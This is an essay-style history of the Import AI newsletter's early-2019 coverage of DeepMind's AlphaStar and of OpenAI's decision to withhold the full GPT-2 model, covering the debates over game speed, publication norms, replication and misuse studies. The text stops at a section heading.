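# Import AI, January to March 2019: AlphaStar, GPT-2 and OpenAI LP

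## Import AI in early 2019 and its report on AlphaStar

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research and policy, written by Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who in early 2019 was also policy director of OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco. People in the field went on arguing about three events from the first quarter of that year. On 24 January DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, revealed that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional players of the video game StarCraft II. On 14 February OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, but withheld the full version. On 11 March OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money but capped their returns. Clark had an outsider's view of AlphaStar, but GPT-2 and OpenAI LP came from his own employer. Issue 134 of the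 newsletter carried an item on GPT-2, and no issue that quarter covered the founding of OpenAI LP.

AlphaStar and GPT-2 are both neural networks. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the system's builders, describes such a network as layers of numbers, in which adjustable functions compute each layer from the layers before it. The adjustable numbers in those functions are the network's parameters. Weights are the values that training gives them, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Compute is the amount of computer processing used to train or run it. A language model, such as GPT-2, is a network that has learned to predict the next word of a text, which also lets it write text. Both laboratories aim in the long term to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable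 work.

### What an issue contained

An issue from this period had about ten items. Most summarised one paper or dataset, covering what the researchers built, how it scored and where to read more, followed by a note headed "Why this matters" in which Clark gave his own opinions. In *Import AI 140*, for example, Clark described a dataset of traffic-camera footage from NVIDIA and two universities, and wrote in the note that he wished the researchers had discussed surveillance. Matthew van der Merwe, a regular contributor, wrote a policy section that Clark edited lightly. A section called "OpenAI Bits & Pieces" carried news from Clark's employer, and the issue ended with a short science fiction story.

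In *Import AI 129*, Clark described an Uber system that invents obstacle courses and learns to walk across them, while van der Merwe reported a survey in which 82% of Americans wanted AI and robots managed carefully. A week earlier, issue 128 had covered a Google software library for protecting users' data during training and a Chinese method for reading body positions from video. Clark thought the method could pick out unusual behaviour in a crowd of protesters as easily as it could run a fitness game. In issue 132, he argued that AI research was splitting into "small compute and big compute", with academics on one side and rich companies on the other, and called the trend "a bit worrying".

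Clark's work at OpenAI sometimes overlapped with his work on the newsletter. Also in issue 132, van der Merwe summarised a careers report, according to which working on US AI policy could do a great deal of good, and policy jobs at laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI were a good way to enter the field. Clark added a signed note below the summary, openly recruiting for the OpenAI policy team he directed.

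Issue 140 refers to "Sunday March 31st" as the present. Counting back one week per issue puts issue 131, which covers AlphaStar, at 28 January, issue 134 at 18 February, issue 137 at 11 March and issue 139 at 25 March.

### How AlphaStar learned the game

StarCraft II is a war game, usually for two players, who each play as one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg. A player sends workers to gather resources, spends the resources on buildings and fighting units, and tries to destroy everything the opponent has built. Players act at the same time, and a "fog of war" hides whatever a player's own units cannot see, so players have to scout while running an economy and a battle. They call managing the economy and planning ahead "macro", and controlling individual units in a fight "micro". DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of 24 January, reports that the program had about 10²⁶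 legal actions at every step.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in two stages. In the first, the network learned to imitate human players from anonymised game replays that Blizzard, the game's publisher, had released. This stage alone produced an agent that beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at roughly the level of a Gold-league human, in 95% of games.

Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, was surprised that imitation worked at all over a game as long as StarCraft. An imitator learns what experts do in the situations that experts get into. One mistake takes it into a situation the replays do not cover, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. If the expected loss at each step is ε, the worst-case loss over T steps grows in proportion to T²ε, because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and affect all the steps that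 remain. Doubling the length of the game therefore quadruples the worst-case loss, and a StarCraft game lasts thousands of steps.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the training procedure adjusts an agent's weights according to whether it wins. In a game like this, a program that practises only against itself can cycle through strategies without improving, like a player switching from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. DeepMind therefore set up a league in which agents that had started from imitation played one another. From time to time it froze an existing agent, kept it as an opponent and branched off a new one. The agents had different goals, such as beating a particular rival, or beating a range of rivals while building more of a certain unit. The league ran for 14 days, with 16 of Google's specialised AI chips for each agent, and an agent could get through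 up to 200 years of play, or some ten million ten-minute games. Risky early rushes did well at first, but later agents dropped them for sturdier strategies, such as training extra workers to build a bigger economy.

In issue 131, Clark picked out this mixture of imitation and league play as one of the more interesting things about AlphaStar. Later in the issue, he faulted a program by Vivo, a Chinese phone maker, for using imitation in a similar game, because human examples had spared it much of the hard exploration. He mentioned that human examples had done the same for AlphaStar, but did not fault DeepMind for it.

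### Ten wins and a loss

AlphaStar's first professional opponent was Dario Wünsch (TLO), whom it beat 5–0 in December 2018. TLO specialises in Zerg but had to play Protoss, the only race DeepMind had trained AlphaStar to use. After another week of training, on 19 December, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, 5–0. DeepMind announced both results in a live broadcast on 24 January, during which MaNa played AlphaStar once more and won.

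He was facing a different agent. In December, AlphaStar had read the game state directly from the software and could see everything on the map not hidden by fog at once. Humans see one screenful at a time and must move the camera to see more. The January agent also had to move the camera, and it had trained for only seven days.

It is unclear which of these handicaps mattered. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, suspected both the camera and the short training. The agents that played TLO had trained for about as long as the January agent, and during training they lost 94% of their games against the agents that went on to beat MaNa. But Korzekwa could not rule out that AlphaStar had always had exploitable flaws and that MaNa needed six games to find one. The flaw, according to a commenter on the LessWrong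 copy of the analysis, was that AlphaStar chased MaNa's flying transport with three units that cannot shoot at flying targets, when building a single unit of another type would have dealt with it.

Clark's account of the results was brisk and a little muddled. In one sentence he wrote that DeepMind had won five matches against one professional, "proving" that its systems could out-compete humans at the game. He gave the full 10–0 record and the loss only in the last lines of the item.

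### Speed or strategy

Much of the skill in StarCraft is physical. Professionals issue hundreds of commands a minute, a rate known as actions per minute, or APM, and a program without limits can win fights just by controlling its units quickly and precisely. Choi, who worked on AlphaStar's interface, compares this to chess played at a microsecond per move, which would become a problem of program optimisation with hardly any room for planning. If AlphaStar had won on speed, its victories would be much weaker evidence that a machine can plan and outthink an opponent.

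DeepMind's announcement attributed AlphaStar's wins to better macro and micro decisions "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface". AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute in the matches, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and its reactions took 350 milliseconds on average. In DeepMind's internal ratings, an agent with the camera restriction was almost as strong as one without it.

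Aleksi Pietikäinen argued the reverse in a blog post that Boing Boing summarised. He said that AlphaStar won through bursts of speed and precision that no human could produce, and that DeepMind most likely knew it. Human players "spam click", repeating useless commands out of habit, and he thought AlphaStar had learned the habit from their replays. He suspected that DeepMind could not train it away and had loosened the speed limit to allow for it, and that the agent then learned to use the extra speed in battle.

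Clark put this argument directly beneath DeepMind's result, four days after the announcement, without taking a side. He asked whether DeepMind could restrict AlphaStar's actions "enough for it to learn to outwit humans more strategically", and hoped to see a stronger version with a human-like view of the map. This was restrained for an author who worked at a rival laboratory with its own program for the video game Dota 2. But he left out DeepMind's APM figures and reaction times, which were meant to answer the argument.

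Those averages could not have answered it anyway, because they don't show when a player acts. A player who does little for a minute and then fights for five seconds at 500 APM can still have a modest average for the game. On 29 January, the day after issue 131, DeepMind added a clarification to its announcement, saying that TLO's total looked high because of rapid-fire hotkeys and certain key bindings, and that AlphaStar's "effective APM bursts are sometimes higher than both players". DeepMind had now conceded that TLO's total was a poor benchmark and that Pietikäinen's premise about bursts was right, but it kept the sentence crediting AlphaStar's decision-making.

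Korzekwa went through the replays to see what the actions were. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar had the lower average (180 APM to 270) and also the lower five-second peak (495 to 615), which looks fair enough. But MaNa peaked early on, flicking back and forth between his workers and a building without giving either any orders. AlphaStar peaked in the battle that probably decided the game, and most of those actions were precisely timed commands to fighting units. In 15 other replays, professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but typically peaked at 200 to 350 in it, and Korzekwa could not confidently find anyone above 450 in a fight. In each of its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar had a combat peak of nearly 500 or more, with perfect accuracy. (Idle clicks are cheap. Korzekwa raised his own average from 50 to 130 by adding pointless commands, and played about as well as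 before.)

He concluded that AlphaStar had probably won the matches because of its speed, but that this was harder to prove than DeepMind's critics supposed. That seems about right. He judged by eye which seconds counted as combat, and says he is no expert at the game. More importantly, nobody replayed the December games with a slower AlphaStar, so we can only guess how it would have done without the bursts.

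### AlphaStar under limits

The closest thing to a rerun came on 30 October 2019, when Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described a new version of AlphaStar in the *Nature* paper *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The paper also provided the technical details Clark had been waiting for. In issue 131 he had promised a "lengthier writeup" once DeepMind published more, so none was due during the quarter.

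The new AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know when they were facing a machine. A good deal had changed since December:

| | December 2018 matches | 2019 online games |
|---|---|---|
| View | Whole map, minus the fog | One camera view at a time |
| Action limit | Looser | 22 actions in any five seconds |
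| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, as and against |
| Maps | One | Four |
| League training | 14 days | 44 days |
| Final games | Five each against TLO and MaNa | 30 with each race |
| Result | 10–0 | Ratings of 6,275 (Protoss), 6,048 (Terran) and 5,835 (Zerg) |

Those ratings put AlphaStar in Grandmaster, the top league, with every race, and above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Its limit of 264 actions a minute is hard to compare with human figures. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a second post under that title that accompanied the paper, explains that one such action can add up to three to the game's count of actions per minute (APM). Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar's peak APM was still well below that of its human opponents. AlphaStar also needed about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw, and it decided in advance when to look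 again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to unexpected events. TLO, by then an adviser to the project and a co-author, judged the conditions very fair.

Clark had asked in January whether a restricted AlphaStar could still outwit people, and it could outwit all but a small fraction of players. The result also counts against Pietikäinen's theory that DeepMind was unable to restrict the program, because the new agents started from human replays, as the old ones had, and coped with a strict limit.

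The later evidence about the December matches mostly favours him, though. To check their method, Vinyals and colleagues calculated TLO's rating from his 200 most recent games and got 6,334, a little above AlphaStar's best. Under their formula, a player rated d points above an opponent wins with probability Φ(d/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so TLO would have a 54% chance of beating the Protoss agent. The unrestricted version had beaten him in all five games. The comparison is loose, because much else had changed and TLO had been playing an unfamiliar race in December.

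TLO was a member of the team and had no reason to disparage the earlier version of AlphaStar, but in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, he called its style before the limits "a little bit degenerate". He said it often favoured a single type of unit and finished the game with one perfectly executed attack. Its strategies grew more varied soon after the limits came in.

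Vinyals and colleagues also varied only the action limit, in a simplified setting with one race and one map. Agents were much weaker under a tighter limit, and also weaker under a looser one. They suggest the looser limit may have led agents to refine their unit handling instead of exploring strategies, which fits what TLO saw. The result does not quite settle the argument about the December matches, because these agents were tested against other agents. An agent with narrow plans and inhuman aim might lose to other agents and still beat a person.

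Even after AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses in its play. The online trial did not measure how it would fare against someone who played it repeatedly to find them. Garisto (2019), reporting for *Nature*, quoted an expert who called it the strongest StarCraft program to date but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". A later program, StarCraft Commander, beat top professionals at a live event, and *SCC* (2021) reports that it needed an order of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar.

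## GPT-2 and the case for withholding the full model

People argued about how good AlphaStar was. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 three weeks later, people argued about both how good it was and who should be allowed to have it, because OpenAI had withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake or abusive text.

### Learning tasks from web pages

GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, over ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe how they built it in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They wanted a large, varied collection of text that people had thought worth reading, so they gathered web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links with at least three "karma", a measure of other users' approval. After they removed duplicates and all Wikipedia articles, slightly over 8 million documents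 remained, or 40 gigabytes of text.

A network that predicts the next word, as GPT-2 does, also gives a probability to any whole text, by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and predicts again. (Strictly, it works with "tokens", which are words or pieces of words, and it can look back over 1,024 of them.)

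OpenAI didn't train GPT-2 specifically to translate, summarise or answer questions, but the web pages in its training data contain many examples of people doing these things. Some pages quote a sentence in French and then explain it in English, and Radford and colleagues reasoned that a model good enough at predicting such pages would have to learn some translation. A user could then get a translation by typing text that a translation should follow.

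The researchers used the same method to get summaries. Online, people often put "TL;DR" (short for "too long; didn't read") before a summary of a long post. The researchers took news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, added "TL;DR:" to the end of each, had GPT-2 write 100 tokens, and used the first three sentences it generated as the summary. They scored the results with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. GPT-2 averaged 21.40 with the cue and 15.03 without it, so it had evidently learned what usually follows "TL;DR". The summaries were still bad. Three random sentences from the article scored 20.98, and the article's first three sentences scored 31.55. GPT-2 also got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash.

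It did better on tests with one-word answers, which are closer to what it had trained on. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of 14 February, listed several records, including these:

| Test | GPT-2 | Previous record | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: guess the last word of a passage | 63.24% | 59.23% | over 95% |
| Winograd schemas: work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.70% | 63.7% | over 92% |
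| Children's Book Test: choose the missing common noun from ten options | 93.30% | 85.7% | 96% |

GPT-2's LAMBADA record is less solid than it looks because it depended on a filter. The model first scored 52.66%, below the old record, because many of its guesses could continue the sentence but not end it. The researchers then filtered out very common words, which raised the score to 63.24%. The earlier record-holder had worked under a different restriction, choosing only words that already appeared in the passage. The paper explains this, but the announcement's table leaves it out. GPT-2 still made real progress on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. It scored 8.6 without the filter, compared with a previous best of 99 and about 1 or 2 for people.

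Radford and colleagues trained four versions of the model, and scores on LAMBADA rose with size, from 46% with 117 million parameters to 55% with 345 million, 60% with 762 million and 63% with 1.5 billion. The largest was still improving when they stopped training it. For practical purposes, though, they called GPT-2's performance on tasks it had not trained for "far from use-able".

### Good enough half the time

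OpenAI was worried by how well GPT-2 could write. Given an opening on almost any subject, the model could continue in the same style for a page or more, and one sample was a news report about the discovery of unicorns that speak English. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had picked its published samples by hand, but thought them "not too unrepresentative". It estimated that about half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

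A 50% success rate would ruin a product that answers customers unsupervised, but it matters much less to a propagandist, who can delete the bad output. Users could also steer the model by training it a little further on a particular kind of text. In OpenAI's example, a model trained further on Amazon reviews could write a review with a star rating chosen by the user.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept

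Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, says the field expects AI researchers to put the software behind a paper online promptly, often including the trained model, so that others can check the work and build on it. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) called GPT-2 the first known case of a major research organisation keeping AI work secret for safety reasons.

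On 14 February, OpenAI published the paper, the 117-million-parameter model (*GPT-2 6-month follow-up* later gave its size as 124 million) and the code for producing text with it. OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger models, the dataset and the training code. It let some journalists try the full model, including the reporter who wrote MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019). The paper explained how to collect the data and gave the network's dimensions, so a competent team with enough computers could train its own copy.

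In its February announcement, OpenAI did not say when or whether it would release the rest, so people were arguing about a model that might stay private for good. OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. It adopted "staged release" in May, when it published the 345-million-parameter model and added an update to the same web page. Under this policy, it would release the family of models gradually and study the effects after each step. The two texts now appear one after the other on that page, so readers can easily mistake the May policy for the original plan. A later article in MIT Technology Review described the policy as a revised stance.

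### Buying time and setting a precedent

OpenAI listed four possible misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). People were already doing all of these by hand, and OpenAI was concerned that automation would lower the cost. Political operators already used fake accounts and dedicated teams to harass people online, and a program that writes to order would let them do much more for the same money.

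Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the announcement, drew a lesson from social media in a conversation with two Facebook researchers that Axios reported. He said the designers of Twitter and Facebook had not considered that they might be changing public debate in a democracy, and "now we're paying the price".

In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and it presented GPT-2 as a possible early case. It compared AI with biotechnology and cybersecurity, where researchers had long debated which results to publish, and hoped that GPT-2 would start a similar debate in AI. It called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

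OpenAI wrote that some researchers could already rebuild GPT-2 and publish it. It argued that withholding the weights would limit how many could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It did not propose withholding the underlying research, since the same techniques were central to AI as a whole. It also asked governments to monitor the spread and abilities of AI systems more systematically. Clark still supported this five years later, according to Willison (2024), but by then he was also urging extreme caution about giving governments new powers, because they would not give those powers back.

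OpenAI therefore had two reasons for withholding the weights, to buy time and to set a precedent. Buying time works only if GPT-2 could do serious harm, others are slow to copy it, and somebody uses the delay to prepare. Setting a precedent could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 is harmless, provided that a later model will be dangerous and other laboratories follow the precedent. Clark's statements to the press fit the second reason better. He predicted that the technology would take "one or two years" to become useful for disinformation, and told MIT Technology Review that "we're trying to get ahead of this".

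### Zelikman and Howard

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended the decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. His main fear was astroturfing, in which a company or government fakes public support for its position. When the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, decided to scrap its net neutrality rules, many of the comments in favour were fake, and they were recognisable because nearly all followed the same format. Paying people to write varied comments is slow and expensive. GPT-2 could generate any number of different comments, each short enough to hide the model's trouble staying consistent.

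Zelikman went through the ways people might adapt to a freely available model and liked none of them. Websites could verify every user, but that would end anonymity, and people could sell verified accounts. People could listen only to those they already trust, which would formalise echo chambers. They could write longer, more complex posts, but better programs might soon imitate those too.

He did not think OpenAI could prevent any of this for long. He expected a copy to be online within a few months, and conceded that the corporations and governments with most to gain from GPT-2 could pay for their own. He saw legislation as the answer, and thought withholding the model gave lawmakers some opportunity to pass it. Meanwhile, OpenAI could share the model with non-profit institutions, under contract, for defined research. He would have preferred a fixed delay, but did not believe the law and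 the field could catch up within any set period. He also valued GPT-2 as a "toy example" on which researchers could practise such decisions before the stakes were higher.

Zelikman is more convincing about the danger than about the remedy. If the most likely astroturfers can afford their own copy of the model, withholding the weights mostly stops smaller astroturfers. A few months is also very little time to pass a law.

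Jeremy Howard's position is harder to classify. Howard co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches AI and develops software for it. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after the announcement, compared the model to a software flaw. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw should help people prepare before publishing the details. If the details come out without warning, attackers have a "zero-day", which can cause enormous damage. Howard was not sure he wanted "to promote a norm that zero-day threats are OK in AI".

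He also estimated how much warning OpenAI was giving before others could copy GPT-2. Training the first GPT had taken a month on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 had about ten times the parameters, so he assumed it would take 80 processors for a month, or ten servers rented at $7.34 an hour each. That comes to about $5,300 per server and $50,000 in all, which he doubled to allow for trial and error. He thought another organisation would need at least a couple of months to copy the model.

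Howard also saw the $100,000 price as an argument for releasing the model. The attacker he feared most, a foreign power trying to swing an election, could easily find the money, while small organisations could not. He thought the only practical defence was for many people to have the same tools, so that they could learn to spot machine-written propaganda and push back against it. Much of the essay makes this case, because he thought nobody had yet made it well, but he wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about what OpenAI should do. By the following week he had made up his mind, and he told Axios that OpenAI "did the right thing here, even if they communicated it sub-optimally".

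Howard's comparison with computer security is weak in one respect. A software company can respond to a warning with a patch that protects the users who install it, but no patch can stop readers from believing a fake article. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined the comparison after the GPT-2 debate and concluded that openness probably does less for security in AI than in computer security. (Dafoe had commented on a draft of OpenAI's announcement.) If that is right, Howard's argument for release is somewhat weaker. The lack of a patch also weakens the argument for delay, because it is unclear what anyone was supposed to prepare in the meantime.

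### How Clark covered it

Clark co-wrote the announcement, so in *Import AI 134* (2019) he was reporting on his own work. He gave it little prominence. The headline listed items on robots, translation and fake audio instead, and GPT-2 came near the end, just before the short story. The item opened with OpenAI's own summary, copied word for word, including the "we". Clark added that the release had set off a "fairly significant and robust discussion" about larger models, publication norms and how to deal with the media, but he did not say what anyone had argued. The longest passage he wrote for the item was about spending three or four days in "a tricky conversation" on Twitter, which had left him more sympathetic to articles about how frequent use of the site affects people's mental health.

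The item did not mention that OpenAI had withheld the full model. It said that the release included a discussion of "the policy implications of releasing increasingly larger AI models", but readers had to follow the link to learn of the decision. The item had no "Why this matters" note and named no critics, although three weeks earlier Clark had put Pietikäinen's attack on AlphaStar directly beneath DeepMind's result. Clark had a stake in the dispute and may have had good reason to keep his opinions out of his newsletter, but that hardly explains why he left out the decision to withhold the model, which was the central fact.

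He had been more open with journalists. He told MIT Technology Review that when OpenAI's staff began testing the program, they "quickly discovered it's possible to generate malicious-esque content quite easily". He also said he had used it to write passages of short science fiction, with surprising success. His colleagues Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage discussed the decision with outside researchers in *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model*, an episode of The TWIML AI Podcast dated 25 February 2019.

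Elsewhere in issue 134, Clark did give his opinion on a similar problem. Google had assembled thousands of phrases spoken by its speech-synthesis programs to help researchers in a competition build detectors for fake audio. Clark thought it valuable for companies to discuss "the potential second-order effects of technologies they work on", but he doubted that the contest between fakes and detectors would stabilize as both improved. He did not mention that his employer had just raised the same question about text.

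## The case for publishing GPT-2, and what the staged release showed

Many language researchers disagreed with OpenAI's decision, and Howard described the academic reaction as largely negative. People who worked on AI policy mostly liked the decision, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They welcomed an attempt to work out rules for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky itself.

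### The critics' arguments

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning academic, thought GPT-2 was good but ordinary work. OpenAI had applied standard tools to an interesting new dataset, and he expected that dozens of laboratories could have done the same within a month or two. He thought fake text could do harm, and in 2015 he had trained a network to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But if OpenAI had no special lead, he could not see what it gained by withholding the model.

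Zelikman, who defended OpenAI, gave a fair account of this complaint in The Gradient. Most critics accepted that GPT-2 beat earlier models, but they credited more data and compute, with little new in the method. He replied that it was useful to know how far existing methods could go with more resources. On WikiText-103, a test made from Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 17.48 without training specific to the test, beating the previous record of 18.3, set by a model trained on that collection. The complaint weakens the case for secrecy, because a familiar method is easy to copy, but it has no bearing on how convincing GPT-2's text is.

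Lipton also objected to the publicity. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* describes how OpenAI briefed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they published nothing before an agreed time. Such briefings are normal, but this one meant that stories about a dangerous AI came out on the same day as the paper, before other researchers had time to examine it. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reports that François Chollet, creator of the Keras programming library, was among those who called the release a fear-mongering publicity stunt. Lipton allowed that OpenAI's concern might be genuine, but thought a press campaign was a bad way to open a serious discussion.

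Anima Anandkumar, director of machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, told a panel including two OpenAI researchers that secrecy would hurt students and academics with few resources. She said it would do little to stop malicious people, who could rebuild the model from the paper. The digital-rights group EFF feared that other companies would follow OpenAI and publish less, until AI research looked like "an arms race between corporate giants". It wanted OpenAI to at least give academics the full model.

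Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at The Gradient, made the fullest case for release in an open letter published there, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, which hurt people whatever they believe, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs, which lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later gave schoolchildren the same power, and society coped fairly well because everyone had heard of it. Zhang expected society to cope with fake text too, provided that people came across it. They were much more likely to see it in websites and artworks that others build on open models than on OpenAI's research blog.

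He also thought that researchers needed the weights so they could check the model and build on it immediately. Nobody doubted OpenAI's results, he wrote, but its reputation rested on earlier work it had published openly, and less honest laboratories would also ask people to take their word.

Zelikman answered the Photoshop comparison by arguing that people mostly use pictures to support what they have put in words. Someone who stops trusting photographs can still read the caption, but getting by without trusting text is much harder. In practice the two men disagreed little, since Zhang would have accepted a short delay as long as OpenAI named an end date.

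### Import AI on licences and reproducibility

Clark returned to the subject of publication twice that quarter without mentioning GPT-2. In *Import AI 135*, Clark (2019) described Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, which let developers publish software while forbidding particular uses, such as surveillance. He thought they gave developers slight control over how people used their work, but would fail against malicious users, who were "likely to ignore any restrictions". *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses Is Necessary* reports that around 40,000 software and model repositories used these licences by the end of 2023, including Meta's language model Llama 2.

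In issue 137, Clark covered a blog post in which John Langford of Microsoft Research argued that conferences should encourage authors to submit their code but not require it. Langford called reproducibility "a value but not an absolute value", and gave the example of DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, which he thought was worth publishing even though few people could reproduce it. This partly answers Zhang, because a paper can teach the field something before anyone has checked it. Clark commented that balancing reproducibility against potential harm was "one of the main challenges of current AI research". He named a DeepMind researcher who favoured holding back some details, but did not name OpenAI, which had done so less than a month earlier.

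### How long the head start lasted

Howard and Zelikman had both reckoned OpenAI's head start in months. A full-sized public copy took about six.

By around June 2019, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had already trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Google's AI chips. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, his account of the work, describes much trial and error with badly documented software. He intended to publish the model in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to its staff and other researchers. His model was also not as good as the original, and in *Addendum* he conceded that releasing it would have had much less impact than releasing GPT-2 itself.

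In late August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 that they had built at Brown University. Their post, *OpenGPT-2*, was subtitled "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, treats their work as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. That inference is reasonable, although there is no sign that a bad actor did so.

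Clark (2024), by then at Anthropic, a rival laboratory, looked back on GPT-2 in *Import AI 375*. He cited a public estimate that it had cost about $50,000 to train, the same figure Howard gave before doubling it, and reckoned that the same training would now cost $250. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put it at around $20. Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls more than a hundredfold in five years. Training one of the newest models, however, costs far more than a university group could raise, so withholding its weights should delay replication for longer than it did in 2019.

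Clark also suspected that slow release had backfired. He thought it had led to more replications than publishing the model would have, because people saw OpenAI break a norm and wanted to prove it wrong. He may be right, but the number of replications is a poor measure of success. Publication in February would have made replication unnecessary by giving everyone the model, six months before the Brown copy appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later saw a commercial use for discouraging replication through release. In an October 2022 email to the board, which Willison (2026) quotes from court evidence, he proposed releasing a small model partly because it would discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it harder for new projects to get funding.

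### Whether readers believed it and anyone misused it

OpenAI spent the months of delay studying the model with outside partners. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Most of them, including Clark, worked at OpenAI, so OpenAI was largely evaluating its own work. The partners could publish only with OpenAI's written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds.

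Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people found GPT-2's news stories credible. In their first study, they had three versions of the model continue a *New York Times* article and picked the three or four most readable of every 20 attempts. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. They found the 774-million and 1.5-billion models' stories credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real *Times* articles.

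Picking the best attempts shows what a propagandist with an editor could do, but a spammer would automate the whole process. In the second study, a program removed stray advertisements and similar text, and nobody chose among the stories. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people for each model. Each person read one story, based on the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The combined scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

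Many readers could not follow the logic of what they read. One complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written the story. Others noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall. This supports Zhang's premise that ignorance makes people easy to fool.

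Some evidence also supports his remedy. Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment in which online workers did about as well as chance at telling machine text from human text, while students who had first gone through several examples together did much better. In another, a tool that highlights suspiciously predictable words raised untrained people's accuracy from 54% to 72%. But this kind of training only needs examples, which OpenAI could publish without the weights.

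To study extremist propaganda, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained copies of GPT-2 further on white-supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts, then generated around 50 passages from each copy. When they compared the most distinctive words and sorted the passages by topic, the four ideologies were clearly distinct. The models still made mistakes. For example, the white-supremacist copy attacked Christianity for several lines, apparently because one of its source texts set out such arguments in order to rebut them. The study shows that GPT-2 could imitate an ideology with few resources, but the researchers had not tested whether its propaganda would persuade anyone.

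OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no malicious code or direct misuse. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk to media attention after the February announcement, which gives some support to the complaints about publicity. They also say this kind of monitoring would miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

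In 2024, Clark wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's original list had since happened, but mostly with much better systems, much later, and with less serious effects so far than he had feared. The most disruptive use, producing low-grade content to make money online, was not on the list. He thought his team had gone wrong by imagining "an evil OpenAI", when few groups had comparable skill and money. Misuse spread once there were chatbots anyone could use. He also regretted making claims without experiments to support them, such as that people would use GPT-2 for impersonation.

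### Catching machine-written text

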